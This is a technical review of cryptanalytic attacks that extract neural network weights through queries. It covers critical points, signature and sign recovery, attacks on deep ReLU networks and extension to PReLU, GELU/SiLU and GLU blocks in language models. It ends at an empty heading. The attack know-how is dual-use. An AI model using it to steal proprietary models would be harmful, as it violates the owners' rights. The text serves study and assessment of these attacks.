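Carlini and colleagues claim in their abstract that their attack needs 100 times fewer queries than prior work, and in their discussion of related work that it needs 1,000 times fewer. The table supports neither as a general figure. The new attack used 64 times fewer queries in the one comparison where both attacks succeeded on a network with two hidden layers, but it needed more queries than the earlier attack with one hidden layer. The larger claim may rest on the "tens to hundreds of millions of queries" that they attribute to Rolnick and Körding in the same passage, but their own runs of that method used 4 million and 34 million.

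The claimed improvement in precision is the same in both places, a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The table supports this claim, with the largest weight error reduced by a factor of between 2^24 and 2^28.5.

In September 2026, Abad and colleagues applied the hundredfold saving to the wrong comparison, writing that the 2020 attack used 100 times fewer queries than the attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The 2020 attack actually used at least twice as many.

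### How they measured the error

The simplest measurement compares the two networks on random inputs. Carlini and colleagues drew a billion inputs for each network and recorded the largest difference in output. They use this as the error that at most one input in a billion exceeds (δ = 10⁻⁹), but the sample is slightly too small to support that. If exactly one input in a billion had a larger error, a billion random draws would miss all such inputs with a probability of about 37%. If three in a billion did, the probability would be about 5%.

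The result also depends on the domain from which the test inputs are drawn. Carlini and colleagues describe it in one place as the cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1, and in another as a ball whose radius equals the number of inputs. They consider this ball large enough to reach both sides of every neuron's boundary. The ball contains the cube, so a worst-case bound for the ball also holds for the cube, but a random sample from one gives weaker evidence about the other.

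Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard. The proof by Jagielski and colleagues uses a function of three neurons,

B(t) = ReLU(t − a) + ReLU(t − b) − 2·ReLU(t − (a + b)/2),

which is zero everywhere except for a small triangular bump between a and b. Suppose t is the sum of a chosen subset of the numbers 3, 5 and 9, with an input of 0 or 1 deciding whether each number is included. With a bump between 7.5 and 8.5, the network outputs 0.5 for the subset {3, 5}. With a bump between 9.5 and 10.5, it outputs zero for every subset, because none adds up to 10. Deciding whether such a network equals the one that always outputs zero therefore means deciding whether some subset has a given sum, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every long list of numbers.

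Carlini and colleagues instead computed upper bounds in two ways. In one, they match the copy's neurons to the original's and rescale them, then track the remaining differences in the weights through the network, layer by layer.

Let A and b be a layer's true weights and biases, and Ã and b̃ the matched copies. Write ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, which is its largest singular value. If the layer's true inputs have length at most H and the copy's inputs are off by at most e, the copy's outputs are off by at most

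‖Ã‖·e + ‖Ã − A‖·H + ‖b̃ − b‖.

The ReLU that follows can't increase this error, so it becomes e for the next layer.

A copy of the two-neuron example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 1, might have 4.001 in place of the weight 4. With two inputs, the ball is a disc of radius 2. The inputs carry no error, so the first layer's error is at most 0.001·2 = 0.002. The output weights (2, 3) can magnify it by at most √13 ≈ 3.6, which bounds the output error at 0.0072. The true worst error is 0.004, close to (0, 2). The bound is larger because it allows for errors in both neurons, although only the first has any.

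The formula printed in the paper is e·‖Ã − A‖ + ‖b̃ − b‖. This can't be right, because e is zero in the first layer, so the formula leaves out every error in that layer's weights. It would give a bound of zero for the copy above. The mistake may be only in the text. The reported worst-case errors are all larger than the sampled ones, as valid bounds must be, but that doesn't prove the software used a correct formula.

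The ratio of worst-case error to sampled error grows with depth. It is about 3 for networks with one hidden layer, 26 to 60 for those with two, and 315 for the network with three. A bound that overestimates a little at each layer would produce this pattern, so the table's worst-case figures may overstate the error in the copies of the deeper networks.

The other method is mixed-integer linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Once these variables are fixed, both networks are linear, and the solver finds the input at which their outputs differ most. This gives the true maximum instead of an overestimate, but the method only suits small networks because the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Comparing a 10-20-20-1 network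 with its copy already involves 80 such variables. Solvers have a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁰, and three of the worst-case errors in the table are smaller than that, so those three must have been calculated from the weights.

### How many queries should an attack need?

An attack needs at least about one raw-output query per unknown weight, so 30 per weight is within a modest factor of the minimum.

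Rolnick and Körding's estimate for the first layer, O(n_in · (n₁ + n₂ + …) · log n₁), shows how the number of queries grows but omits the constant factor. For the 10-10-10-1 network, the expression inside the O(·) is about 460, while their method took 4.2 million queries for the whole network. Part of the gap is the queries for the second layer, which the estimate doesn't cover. The rest comes from the constant, since fitting each hyperplane takes many short line searches.

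Both figures assume that a line search finds the creases at all. The worst-case networks of Jagielski and colleagues defeat that assumption by using the bump B in two successive layers. Take k input coordinates, give each its own bump, and scale every bump to a height of 1. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(B₁(x₁) + … + Bₖ(xₖ) − (k − 1)).

If even one coordinate lies outside its interval, the bumps add up to at most k − 1 and the output is zero. The output can be positive only inside a box where all k coordinates are in range. With k = 2 and both intervals running from 0.25 to 0.5, the output is 1 at (0.375, 0.375) and 0 at (0.375, 0.8). (Jagielski and colleagues divide each bump by the full width of its interval, which gives a height of only 1/2 and an output that is always zero for k of 2 or more. Dividing by half the width corrects this.)

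If each coordinate has p possible intervals, there are pᵏ boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out at most one of them. For p = 256 and k = 4, this gives about four billion queries. That is more than 1,400 times as many as the 784-128-1 network took, although the box network has only 13 hidden neurons.

### Why a polynomial guarantee is still possible

In the same period, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough for every network with one hidden layer, including networks with more neurons than inputs. Their algorithm returns a copy F′ with

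E[(F(x) − F′(x))²] ≤ ε,

where x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε.

One reason this doesn't contradict the exponential worst case is that the box needs a second hidden layer. With only one hidden layer, every crease is a complete hyperplane, so a bump in one coordinate extends across the whole input space as a slab. A search along that coordinate has only p intervals to check, whereas the box could be in any of pᵏ positions.

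The two results also use different criteria for success. Jagielski and colleagues require the exact function, while Chen and colleagues accept a small average error. The box network's output is at most 1 and is nonzero on only a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the inputs. For p = 256 and k = 4, a copy that always outputs zero has an average squared error below 3·10⁻¹⁰ on uniformly random inputs. That copy needs no queries and would pass most tests of average error, even though it reproduces none of the network's nonzero outputs.

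The same difference appears with a single hidden layer and a single input. Suppose the network's output has a bump with slopes of 1 and −1 and a width of 10⁻⁶ somewhere between 0 and 1. Finding it may take about a million queries, because a halving search measures an output of zero and a slope of zero on both sides of the bump and so skips the space between. But a copy that always outputs zero has an average squared error of only about 10⁻¹⁹, so the theorem doesn't require the attacker to find the bump. Multiplying the output by 10⁹ raises this error to about 0.08, which is no longer negligible, but the weights are then also about 10⁹, and the theorem allows correspondingly more queries.

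Chen and colleagues avoid the halving search by cutting a random line into short intervals of equal length. They measure the gradient at the middle of each interval, take the differences between all pairs as candidate neurons, and fit a weighted sum of the candidates to the network's outputs. This method can't distinguish nearly identical neurons, but Chen and colleagues prove that at most two neurons, or a linear function, can replace a cluster of them. The interval length shrinks with the 4.5th power of the permitted error, so an error of 0.01 requires more than a billion intervals. The theorem shows that the problem is polynomial, but the method is much less practical than the 2020 attack.

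Exact recovery is possible too if the theorem excludes such bumps. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, assume, among other things, that no two pieces of the output along a search line have the same formula. For a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, they then need

O(h·log(1/δ) + hd)

queries, where δ here measures how far the network is from violating the assumptions. Their copy may include an extra linear term, which absorbs any wrong neuron signs, so they don't have to determine the signs at all.

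A tiny random change to the weights is enough to meet the assumptions. If the factor −2 in the bump becomes −2.000001, the slope to the right of the bump is −0.000001 instead of 0, and a halving search can detect that something lies in between. This relies on exact arithmetic. The random changes that Daniely and Granot consider can be as small as 2⁻ᵈ for d inputs, and with 784 inputs, a change that small to an ordinary weight would be lost in 64-bit arithmetic.

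The box is more robust to small changes in the weights, because its second-layer neuron is inactive by a wide margin at most inputs. For two hidden layers, Daniely and Granot therefore add the condition that the output must respond to a change in any first-layer neuron's output, at every point the attacker examines. They also require the first layer to be no wider than the input. Under these conditions, a polynomial number of queries is again enough. The added condition holds for most weights if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. None of the two-hidden-layer networks in the table has a second layer that wide, so the 2020 attack succeeded on networks that this width rule doesn't cover.

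For deeper networks, pseudorandom functions remain an obstacle even if the attacker accepts a small average error. According to *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), if networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions, no efficient algorithm with query access can copy every network with L + 2 hidden layers to within an average squared error of 1/16. A copy that always outputs zero would not meet this standard either.

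These networks are artificial, but training can also produce neurons that are very hard to find. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* tested networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with normally distributed random inputs. Some neurons were active so consistently that switching them off would in practice take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth.

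## Why did recovery stall after a few layers, and how far does it reach now?

Recovery stalled because the 2020 method for finding neuron signatures broke down after about three layers on networks of constant width. Depth seemed to be no longer an obstacle in 2024, when Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the neuron signs of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, but they took the signatures as given, assuming the 2020 method could supply them.

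### Where the time goes

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* combined the 2020 signature recovery and the 2024 sign recovery in one program and timed both. Sign recovery had seemed to be the slow part partly because its original code ran queries through TensorFlow's general prediction function, while the signature code used plain matrix multiplication in another library. For the second layer of a 100-50-50-1 network, finding the signs took 845 seconds with the original code and 20 seconds after switching to the faster library. Taking 15 votes per neuron instead of 200 reduced this to 2 seconds. Finding the signatures took about 200 seconds.

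The gap is much wider for networks trained on real data and for deeper layers. In the table, 16⁽⁸⁾ means eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Most of the listed times are averages over four runs, and none includes the refinement step.

| Network | Training data | Layer attacked | Signatures | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-64-1 | random | 2 | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 784-64-64-1 | MNIST | 2 | 8 or 77 minutes, depending on the training run | 7 seconds |
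| 784-16-16-1 | MNIST | 2 | 19 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 784-16⁽³⁾-1 | MNIST | 2 | 31 minutes | 1 second |
| 784-16⁽³⁾-1 | MNIST | 3 | 19 hours | 0.5 seconds |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 2 | 8 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 4 | 6 of 16 neurons after 36 hours | not reached |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 8 | none of 16 neurons after 36 hours | not reached |

The fourth layer of the last network has only 256 weights. The researchers also gave the program the true weights of all earlier layers, so errors accumulated from those layers can't explain why it failed on the fourth.

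In their headline result, they extracted a 784-64-64-1 MNIST network in 98 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for the older code. The 98 minutes is also a sum of separate runs, each with correct earlier layers. They report that the network has 16,721 parameters, but a 784-64-64-1 network has 54,465. Counting the first layer as if it had 16 neurons gives the smaller number.

They attribute the long times partly to rarely active neurons, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues did, and note that trained networks have many weights close to zero. Filling the gaps in partial signatures also takes longer in deeper layers.

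That explains the slow runs but not the many wrong answers. On the second layer of the 784-16⁽³⁾-1 network, three of the four runs took over 1,000 seconds each and returned 4, 5 and 10 incorrect neurons out of 16. The fourth run took 54 seconds and got every neuron right. *Navigating the Deep*, a revised version of a paper from the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2026, argues that the signature method was incomplete as well as slow. At some critical points its equations have no unique solution, and some of the neurons it accepts belong to deeper layers.

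### Three weights and only two directions

A neuron's weights can't be separated if the previous layer has more active neurons than independent ways to change.

The running example's first layer, with outputs h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), is narrow enough to cause this. Let the second hidden layer have three neurons,

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 3), g₂ = ReLU(h₂ + 1), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1),

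and let the attacker look for the row of a third-layer neuron with the sum g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃ − 13. The true row is (1, 2, 1).

At (2, 1), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 1, so the second layer's outputs are 2, 2 and 7 and the neuron's sum is zero. All three second-layer neurons are active, which makes three unknown weights. But g₃ always changes by as much as g₁ and g₂ together. Raising h₁ by one unit changes the sum by w₁ + w₃, and raising h₂ by one unit changes it by w₂ + w₃. The attacker measures these two effects up to a common factor and finds that they are in the ratio 2 to 3. With a suitable choice of scale,

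w₁ + w₃ = 2 and w₂ + w₃ = 3.

The rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2) all satisfy these equations. The attacker could work out the other two weights if given w₃, but no measurement of slopes near (2, 1) reveals w₃. A version of this network with 784 inputs would have the same problem, because every change to the input would still have to pass through h₁ and h₂.

A program that doesn't check for this still returns an answer. For example, a standard least-squares routine returns the shortest of the possible rows, here (1/3, 4/3, 5/3), whose ratios are all wrong.

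Any earlier layer with too few active neurons can cause this problem. The 2020 attack mostly avoided it because its deepest network, 40-20-10-10-1, narrows towards the output, so the early layers usually have more than enough active neurons. *Navigating the Deep* mentions one earlier attack that recovered a fourth layer, from a network that returns only labels, and notes that this network also narrows sharply at that layer.

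Recovery is much harder when all the hidden layers have the same width. Suppose every layer has eight neurons, each active half the time and independently of the rest. The equations then have a unique solution at about 60% of the third layer's critical points, 44% of the fourth layer's and 23% of the eighth layer's. The shares in real networks are far below these simple estimates. In a 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network trained on MNIST, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique solution, and the share was even lower in deeper layers.

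Leaky ReLU networks provide some further evidence. A Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative sum by a small number instead of replacing it with zero, so every neuron keeps passing on changes and directions aren't lost in this way. Biswas and colleagues compared the two activations on a large synthetic network, giving the attack some access to the target's internals. In the deepest hidden layer, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. But Leaky ReLU didn't do better in every layer and architecture, so lost directions are probably not the only difficulty.

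### Combining incomplete answers

*Navigating the Deep* compensates for the missing directions by combining critical points of the same neuron. Each point leaves a set of possible rows, and the true row, up to scale, must be in every set.

In the example, (2, 0) is another critical point of the third-layer neuron. There h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 3, so the second layer's outputs are 0, 4 and 5. Since g₁ is inactive, raising h₁ changes the sum by w₃ alone, while raising h₂ still changes it by w₂ + w₃. The measured ratio of these changes is 1 to 3, so w₂ is twice w₃. Together with the equations from (2, 1), this gives w₃ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 1, which is the true row.

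But the attacker doesn't know in advance that the two points belong to the same neuron, and the calculation has to test this too. Suppose the equations at one point leave k directions undetermined and those at the other leave m. Matching the two sets then involves k + m unknowns, plus one for the ratio of their scales. Every previous-layer neuron that is active at both points gives one equation. If there are only as many equations as unknowns, a solution normally exists even for points of two different neurons. The attack therefore merges two points only if the number of shared active neurons, ℓ, satisfies

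ℓ > 1 + k + m

and the equations still have a solution. When nothing is undetermined, k and m are zero and the condition becomes ℓ > 1, the familiar requirement that two partial signatures share at least two entries.

The pair in the example fails this condition. Two neurons are active at both points, but with k = 1 and m = 0 the condition requires more than two. The answer is correct, but the attacker could not know that. In a wider layer, two points with k = 1, m = 2 and five shared active neurons would qualify.

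With this method, the attack could use at least 90% of the target layer's critical points in the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network. Intersecting three sets at a time would make more points usable, but the researchers found it too slow. Abad and colleagues describe a version that uses the gradients of all the outputs, though their experiments use networks with only one hidden layer.

### Deeper neurons that pass for the current layer

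The 2020 attack sorts critical points by whether their measurements recur. It assumes that measurements from deeper neurons almost never match, but in a narrow, deep network they match quite often.

Two critical points of the same deeper neuron give matching measurements if the same neurons are active at both points in every layer from the one under attack to the one just before the deeper neuron. If different neurons are active in the layers before the one under attack, each measurement fills gaps in the other, just as genuine partial signatures do.

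A rough count shows why width matters. If 3,000 critical points are spread evenly over 64 hidden neurons, each neuron has about 47 points, or about 1,080 pairs. With eight neurons per layer, each independently active half the time, two points have the same active neurons in a given layer with probability 1/256, so an attacker would find about four false matches for each neuron in the next layer. With 256 neurons per layer, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the attacker would almost certainly find none.

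The new attack filters out critical points from deeper layers in two stages. The first stage tests each point separately. From the measurement at the point, the attack computes the flat boundary that a neuron of the current layer would have there, and about 100 places where this boundary should meet those of neurons already recovered. It then queries the network to check for a crease at each place. If any crease is missing, the point belongs to a deeper layer, as in Rolnick and Körding's walk along a boundary. The 2020 attack used a similar test, but only in its targeted search. Passing the test doesn't prove that a point belongs to the current layer, since a deeper boundary may not bend on the way to any of these places.

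After merging the surviving points into groups, the attack drops any group smaller than a tenth of the largest. For each remaining group, it counts how many points already identified as deeper would also merge with the group, and divides that number by the group's size. The attack rejects a group if this ratio exceeds 0.1 in networks eight neurons wide, or 0.2 in networks 16 wide. It also rejects a group if the ratio is above zero and at least half of the row's entries are missing, because false groups tend to have many gaps.

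These thresholds were set by trial and error, and they can reject a correct group. If only one neuron of the current layer is active at a deeper critical point, the measured vector is that neuron's signature, so the point merges with the correct group and makes it look suspicious. The researchers found two such neurons and now discount points of this kind. On the fourth layer of the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, the complete procedure left only groups that belonged to that layer and missed one neuron, which was never active.

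In wide networks the problem almost disappears. For the fourth layer of a 784-256⁽¹⁶⁾-1 network, 100,000 collected critical points yielded 189 groups of more than two points. Only three of these groups came from other layers, and those had three or four points each.

The difficulty there is that the work of comparing points grows at least with the square of their number. To reduce it, the researchers discard points whose measured weights vary unusually widely. A weight measured at a deeper neuron is a sum over all the active paths that lead to it. If the layers have d neurons, half of them active, and the weights have mean zero and variance σ², then each extra layer of depth multiplies the variance of the measured weights by dσ²/2. The filter helps only if dσ²/2 is greater than 1, and a common way of initialising ReLU networks makes it exactly 1. But the filter did help in the trained 256-wide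 network, where it raised the share of points from the fourth layer from 12% to as much as 26%. The researchers estimate that this would make merging at least five times as fast, but they could not measure the speed-up because their hardware couldn't handle the full computation.

### Results with and without correct earlier layers

On the 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 architecture, where the older code had failed, the new attack recovered at least 93% of the weights that matter in every layer from the fourth on. The fourth layer took 40 minutes and 27 million queries, and the eighth took about four hours and 128 million. As in the earlier tests, the researchers supplied the true weights of the preceding layers.

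A real attacker has to build on their own results from earlier layers, which is harder. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* found that a single wrong neuron sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer. *Navigating the Deep* also ran the attack from start to finish on three networks. In the table, "weights" includes only those that can affect the output, and "coverage" is the share of inputs at which no missing weight has any effect.

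| Network | Result | Weights recovered, all layers | Weights recovered, each layer after the first | Coverage | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 (CIFAR-10) | complete | 99.90% | 90% to 100% | 73% | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 (MNIST) | complete | 99.68% | 85% to 100% | 75% | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 (MNIST) | stopped at layer 7 | – | 90% to 100% up to layer 6, 76% in layer 7 | – | 590 million | over 8 hours |

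(The introduction to the paper gives the CIFAR-10 network one output, while its tables give ten.)

These are the first complete extractions of networks with eight hidden layers, but the overall percentages overstate their accuracy. The first layer is the easiest to recover, and it holds 98% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network and 93% in the smaller MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 copy is missing about 25 weights and the MNIST copy about 20, nearly all of them in deeper layers, and these affect a quarter of all inputs. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of this effect comes from one missing weight in the fourth layer, which affects 23% of inputs. That weight belongs to a neuron that is active 98% of the time.

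The CIFAR-10 copy's output is off by at most 0.036% of the true value on about 73% of inputs, and the MNIST copy's by at most 0.003% on 75% of inputs. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues reported worst-case errors below 10⁻⁷ over the whole domain for their smaller networks, though these were absolute errors rather than relative ones. The new attack used around 40,000 queries per weight, while the 2020 attack never used more than about 310.

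These percentages come from random inputs with every coordinate between −1,000 and 1,000. The researchers chose this large range so that few neurons would be permanently on or off within it. Such inputs look nothing like photographs or handwritten digits, so we can't infer from 73% coverage how often the copy would be right on real images.

In the wider MNIST network, the attack found only 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, and with low precision. It couldn't determine the signs from these, so it never reached the eighth layer. The seventh layer had been recoverable when the researchers supplied the true earlier weights, so the failure must have come from errors and gaps in the attacker's own copy of those weights. The researchers name floating-point error as the main remaining limit on the full attack.

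### The weights that stay missing

Some weights can be missing without harming the copy. They may belong to a neuron that never switches inside the chosen box, in which case the copy's output layer can absorb any effect the neuron has, or they may connect two neurons that are never active together. About 100 weights in each network were missing without any effect, more than the number in a whole hidden layer of the narrow networks. Counting recovered weights can therefore make an attack look worse than it is.

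The missing weights that do have an effect fall into two classes. *Navigating the Deep* calls a weight query-intensive if the attacker could measure it but hasn't found a suitable critical point. It calls a weight unreachable if the earlier neuron is inactive at every critical point of the later one, although both neurons are active elsewhere.

Measurements at a neuron's critical points can miss one of its weights, even in a network with one input x. Let two first-layer neurons output p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 2), and let a second-layer neuron output ReLU(p + w·q − 1), with w positive. The second-layer neuron's only critical point is x = 1, where q is zero, so a measurement there doesn't depend on w. Above x = 2, both q and the second-layer neuron are active, and w changes the output. Rolnick and Körding's method would miss this weight too, because the boundary of q at x = 2 never meets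 the second-layer neuron's boundary at x = 1.

The weight can still be computed from the outputs, so "unreachable" describes a limit of the current method. If the later neuron is the only one in its layer, the output's slope changes by some amount c at x = 1 and by c·w at x = 2, so the ratio of the two changes is w. The attack doesn't use the crease at x = 2 in this way because that crease belongs to a neuron it has already recovered.

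The next table shows how many weights were missing when the researchers attacked each layer using the correct weights for the earlier layers, and what happened when they doubled the number of critical points.

| Network | Critical points per layer | No effect | Unreachable | Query-intensive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | 3,000 | 98 | 5 | 18 | 92% |
| 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | 3,000 | 104 | 8 | 11 | 74% |
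| 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | 6,000 | 102 | 8 | 5 | 75% |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | 3,000 | 130 | 0 | 25 | 71% |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | 6,000 | 96 | 0 | 7 | 80% |

More queries reduce the number of query-intensive weights but not the number of unreachable ones, so coverage hardly changed in the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) has since addressed unreachable weights for networks that return only class labels. It recovered all but the dead and almost-dead neurons in networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

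### How these networks compare with those in use

No later attack on raw outputs appears to have fully extracted a deeper or wider network of this kind. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each step of a sequence, but only to those with at most three recurrent layers. The network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons is closer to a practical size, but the researchers tried only its fourth layer, and the groups of points they found there are not yet complete rows.

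The larger of the two fully extracted eight-layer networks has 64 hidden neurons and about 25,000 weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters, a thousand times as many, and large language models have billions or more. Most networks in use also have convolutions or attention instead of plain fully connected layers, and many compute in 16-bit arithmetic. Qaiss and colleagues say these attacks don't apply to their own image networks partly because the layers don't narrow towards the output.

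## Does the method work with other activations, architectures and outputs?

The attacks described so far measure how the output's slope changes where one neuron switches on or off. Other activations can shrink this change or spread it over a curved band. Max pooling creates creases where no neuron's sum is zero, and an attacker who sees only class labels can't measure slopes. Researchers have found a substitute for the critical point in each case, mostly since 2025.

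### When an inactive neuron still passes something on

A Leaky ReLU multiplies every negative sum by the same small factor s. In a PReLU (parametric ReLU), training sets a separate s for each neuron. When the input crosses to the positive side of a neuron's boundary, the neuron's contribution to the gradient changes from s·a·w to a·w, where w is its weight row and a its outgoing weight. The difference is (1 − s)·a·w, so unless s is exactly 1, the crease remains and still gives the signature.

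Deeper layers become easier in one respect. A neuron with a negative sum still affects the next layer, so no entry of a signature goes missing. Give both first-layer neurons of the running example s = 0.1, and take the next-layer neuron with the sum h₁ + 2h₂ − 4. At (0.5, 2), the first-layer sums are 4.5 and −2.5, so h₁ = 4.5, h₂ = −0.25 and the next-layer sum is zero. Its gradient there is

(3, 4) + 2·0.1·(1, −2) = (3.2, 3.6).

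The attacker can solve for both weights, 1 and 2, up to a common factor. With plain ReLUs, a critical point where the second neuron is inactive gives only the partial signature (1, ?).

The price is a new unknown, the slope s. An attacker who assumed s = 0.2 for the second neuron would get a weight of 1 instead of 2. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* describes two ways to find a neuron's slope and its sign together. One compares the linear maps in two neighbouring regions. At (1/3, 1) in the example, the gradient is (0.9, 0.2) to the left of the first neuron's boundary and (6.3, 7.4) to the right. In terms of the recovered rows,

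(0.9, 0.2) = 0.6·(1, 4/3) + 0.3·(1, −2),

(6.3, 7.4) = 6·(1, 4/3) + 0.3·(1, −2).

The second neuron's coefficient is the same on both sides. The first neuron's coefficient is ten times as large on the right, so s is 0.1 and the neuron is active on that side. The other method splits neurons in two and calculates the slope from second differences.

These methods were needed because the older ways of finding signs work badly for PReLUs. Moving one neuron at a time relies on a side where the output doesn't change, which a PReLU doesn't have. The neuron wiggle still works in principle, but it now requires distinguishing a full effect from a reduced one, rather than from no effect. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* argues that the resulting errors push the running time back towards exponential, especially in wide layers.

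The attack assumes that every slope lies between 0 and 1. Without that assumption, queries can't determine the signs. If P with subscript s is the PReLU with slope s, then for every t

Pₛ(−t) = −s·P₁⸝ₛ(t),

so a neuron with slope 0.1 does the same job as its mirror image with slope 10, once the outgoing weight is adjusted. But then the attacker doesn't need the sign either, and can choose one and fit the slope to it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, use a symmetry that they call flip-and-scaling to drop the limit on slopes.

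Ma and colleagues also address a problem with expanding networks, where one critical point can give too few equations to determine a neuron's incoming weights. PReLUs make this worse because all of those weights are unknown at every critical point, instead of only about half with ReLUs. If a PReLU network has 10 inputs and 20 first-layer neurons, one critical point of a second-layer neuron gives at most 10 independent equations for 20 weights. The 2025 attack doesn't work on highly expanding networks. Ma and colleagues worked out how many linear constraints the hidden values of such a network satisfy, built a signature method that accounts for them, and tested it on several hundred expanding networks that return only labels.

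It is less clear how much Leaky ReLUs help in practice. Biswas and colleagues found an uneven advantage, and their attack used the target's gradients, hidden values and true weights, so an attacker limited to queries might do worse. Even with this access, their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks gave the same label as the target on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

### Activations without a crease

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers several functions that depart further from ReLU, using either raw outputs or labels. HardTanh leaves sums between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to the nearer limit, so each neuron has two parallel creases. The distance between them is 2 divided by the length of the weight row, so queries determine even the row's scale. Either sign works for the row, because HardTanh(−t) = −HardTanh(t)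 and the outgoing weight can absorb the minus. A step function is harder to use in one way, since the output is constant between jumps and only the positions of the jumps carry information. ELU, in its standard form, replaces a negative sum t with eᵗ − 1. Its slope rises smoothly to 1 as t reaches 0 and stays there, so the output has no crease, only a sudden change in curvature.

GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, are smooth everywhere. The 2020 attack seemed to rule them out, since Carlini and colleagues called a piecewise-linear activation fundamental to it. But Rolnick and Körding thought a continuous version of their method might work for sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from one flat level to another.

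In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2026), Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues recovered weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations. Their method requires the activation to be almost linear outside a narrow band of inputs. For example, SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is 9.9995 at t = 10 and −0.0005 at t = −10, where ReLU is 10 and 0. The network's output along a search line therefore consists of almost straight stretches joined by short curves.

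Asselineau and colleagues use both parts. If the attacker measures the gradient in the linear zones on either side of a neuron's band, the difference is close to a·w, as it is for ReLU. Inside the band, they use higher derivatives. If σ is the activation and every other neuron is in a linear zone, the matrix of the output's second derivatives is

a·σ″(w·x + b)·wwᵀ.

For w = (3, 4), the matrix wwᵀ has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16), both multiples of (3, 4). So a single point inside the band gives the signature, including the relative signs of its entries. A sigmoid must be measured inside the band, because it is flat on both sides and the gradients on the two sides don't differ.

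Asselineau and colleagues found signatures easier to recover with several other activations than with ReLU. They could also identify the activation function when the attacker didn't know it. So extraction can work without the crease that the 2020 method required.

The sign problem remains for some smooth activations. Like ReLU, SiLU and GELU satisfy σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, so a neuron and its reflection differ only by a linear term. Asselineau and colleagues analysed this ambiguity, which they call affine symmetry.

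Many current language models use a more complicated unit in their feed-forward blocks, the parts of a Transformer that resemble an ordinary layered network. A gated linear unit multiplies an activated sum by another weighted sum, so that one hidden unit contributes

a·σ(g·x)·(u·x)

to the output. Its second derivatives mix the rows g and u. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, showed how to separate them. The matrix ggᵀ can appear on its own in the second derivatives, but uuᵀ never does, so they search combinations of many measured matrices for ones of the form ggᵀ. They then query the block at pairs of opposite inputs. For SiLU, half the difference f(x) − f(−x) doesn't depend on the sign of g, and half the sum f(x) + f(−x) depends on it linearly. The differences therefore give the sizes of the weights, and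 the sums give the signs.

Measuring second derivatives takes many queries and high precision. Each entry in the matrix of second derivatives needs four queries, so a block with 1,024 inputs needs about four million for the full matrix. The attack also divides differences between outputs by the square of the step size, which magnifies rounding errors more than dividing by the step size would. For blocks with 1,024 inputs from the Qwen language model, Shi and Fu measured second derivatives only along chosen directions. In six layers, restricted to 128 outputs, the copies' median relative errors ranged from 4·10⁻⁸ to 9·10⁻⁶. When the targets computed at lower precision, the median errors ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy reproduced all the stored weights.

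Shi and Fu chose the block's inputs and read its outputs directly. In a complete model, earlier layers compute those inputs and later layers transform the outputs, and nobody has shown how to recover the block's outputs from the model's. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) also studies an internal block, and recovers the directions of its first layer's weight rows from second-order measurements.

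### Convolution and pooling

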